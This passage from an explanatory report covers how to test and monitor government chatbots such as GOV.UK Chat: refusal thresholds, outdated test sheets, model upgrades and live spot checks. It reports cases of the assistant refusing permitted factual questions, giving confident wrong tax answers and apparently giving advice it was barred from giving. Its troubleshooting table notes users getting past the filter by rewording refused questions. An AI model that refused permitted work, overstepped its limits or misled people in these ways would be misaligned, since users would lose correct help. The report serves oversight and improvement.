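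Whether these were false refusals depends on the category. GOV.UK Chat does not give advice, and a question about reducing a tax bill sounds like a request for advice. But GOV.UK Chat could state the published rules on gifts and allowances without recommending anything. The operator needs a boundary case to settle this.

The assistant may also give advice despite the ban. National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reports that the tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that the assistant gave misleading answers on tax and seemed to be giving advice. DSIT disputes this and considers the answers appropriate. Neither view establishes how often the assistant gives advice. Measuring that would require several people to label the same questions independently against a written definition. The 508 blocked tricks are of little use for estimating this rate, because most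 people who want advice simply ask for it.

A system may also be less accurate on some subjects than its overall figure suggests. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a test by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who cannot afford an adviser. The group found the chatbot less accurate on tax than the official 90%, though from a much smaller sample. The chatbot answered a question about £5,000 of bank interest well. But it told the testers that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, when such a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value and may be taxable. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they need not repay a winter fuel payment, although other income could take them over the £35,000 limit. The answer then suggested checking total income, but a reader might stop at the first line.

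Some of these weaknesses may come from the documents the assistant draws on. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that the assistant uses the tax authority's public guidance but not its more detailed manuals. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, it also doesn't use other government websites, such as that of the Office for National Statistics. A stricter confidence threshold could turn some wrong answers on these subjects into refusals, but it could not supply the missing text.

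### Changes that invalidate old settings

A good test result describes one version of the system and one group of users, and the users can change after release. GDS aimed its website pilot at people who rely on GOV.UK to run a business (GDS, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). After the app release, demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). An accuracy figure from one mix of subjects may not hold for another, even if the assistant answers questions on each subject as well as before.

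New rules create new topics that a system may not cover. In April 2026 the government introduced digital reporting for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. When Which? asked a general question about tax on rent, the assistant left this out, although it explained the scheme in detail when asked about it directly. The same answer would have been complete in March, before the change. At the benefits office, a new benefit might have its own secret fraud limit that is missing from the filter, and the model might apply the old benefit's rules to it with high confidence.

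Changes to the documents can also make the test wrong. If the appeal deadline changes from 28 days to 21, a test sheet that still has 28 will count the right answer as wrong and the outdated one as right. Majithia and colleagues predict that their expected answers will start going out of date almost immediately, and plan to update them regularly. The problem is constant for GOV.UK Chat, because GDS's *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) specifies a feed that passes on changes to GOV.UK content almost instantly.

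The developers can test against a frozen copy of the search index, as described in GDS's *govuk-chat*. Because the documents stay fixed, any change in results must come from the software, the model or chance. But this test cannot show whether the answers are right today, so the office also needs to run it on the live documents with an up-to-date test sheet.

Upgrading to a more accurate model can raise the error rate among answers if the threshold stays the same. In the earlier example with four confidence bands, the old model got 184 of 1,000 drafts wrong, and a threshold of 0.80 kept the error rate among answers to 6.3%. Suppose a new model gets only 120 drafts wrong but gives every draft a higher score. If 930 drafts now pass the threshold and 90 of them are wrong, the error rate among answers rises to 9.7%. The office has to use checked answers to find a new threshold before it switches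 models.

The same applies to a model used as a filter. GDS chose GPT-4o for its answer check in 2024 but now uses Claude models, so the favourable test results from 2024 apply to a check it no longer uses. The transparency record lists the exact version of Claude in use in October 2025, which is good practice because the name "Claude" covers many models that behave differently.

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, advises teams to retest after any new data, model release or change to the processing steps. It also recommends version control, which teams need in order to reproduce faults. The benefits office should log the versions of the model, filter instructions, thresholds and documents with every reply. America.gov's operators published no such log, so outsiders had to guess why its refusals changed.

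After any change, even a small one, the office should run the old and new versions on the same questions and read every case where the outcome differs. GDS avoids fixes for particular questions because every improvement has to work across all of GOV.UK, and an exception that gets one refused question answered may also allow answers to a dozen others that should be refused.

### Checking the live service

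Pilot results can be too optimistic. In October 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation of AI tools at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Spot checks of one tool, which summarises asylum cases, found higher error rates in live use than in the pilot, and experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. A question-answering system could also perform worse in live use than in its pilot. Checking a small percentage can be enough if the total is large and staff choose the cases at random, so an operator should publish the number checked and the method of selection along with the percentage.

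GDS uses automated monitoring to flag possible problems for people to review. This helps find known kinds of failure, but it may miss a confident wrong answer about capital gains tax. The benefits office should therefore also review a random sample each week, perhaps 50 answers, 25 sensitivity refusals and 25 low-confidence refusals. Because this sample includes a larger share of refusals than of answers, the office has to weight each group by its actual size before calculating an overall rate.

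In May, after more than 7,800 people had used the live assistant over seven weeks, GDS reported the same level of performance as in the recent pilot but gave no breakdown. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the assistant experimental and added no new figures for accuracy or refusals.

An operator with access to the logs can often trace a problem to one setting. The table lists common patterns, though staff should read a sample of the conversations before they change anything.

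| Symptom in the logs | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity refusals jump overnight across several subjects | A new filter instruction or model version | Restore the previous version, then retest the new one |
| Many flagged questions share one alarming word | The filter reacts to the word instead of the request | Add harmless examples to the filter, or raise its threshold for that category |
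| A user gets an answer by rewording a refused question | The filter judges each message separately | Give the filter the earlier refused question too |
| The answer check blocks many drafts under one rule | The rule is too broad, or the question filter misses a common wording | Rewrite the rule if the drafts are harmless; otherwise add the wording to the question filter |
| Low-confidence refusals cluster on one subject, and most drafts are right | The score is too low for that subject | Recalibrate the score, or lower the threshold for that subject |
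| Low-confidence refusals cluster on one subject, and most drafts are wrong | A gap in the documents or a poor search | Add documents or repair the search; leave the threshold alone |
| High-confidence answers repeat the same error | An outdated or missing document | Correct the document, and route the subject to staff until then |
| Coverage and errors both rise after a model upgrade | The new model gives higher scores | Set a new threshold from checked answers |
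| Errors become more common late in conversations | Earlier messages distort the search or the draft | Pass on fewer earlier messages, and test whole conversations |
| Test accuracy falls although the system has not changed | The expected answers are out of date | Update the test sheet before touching any setting |
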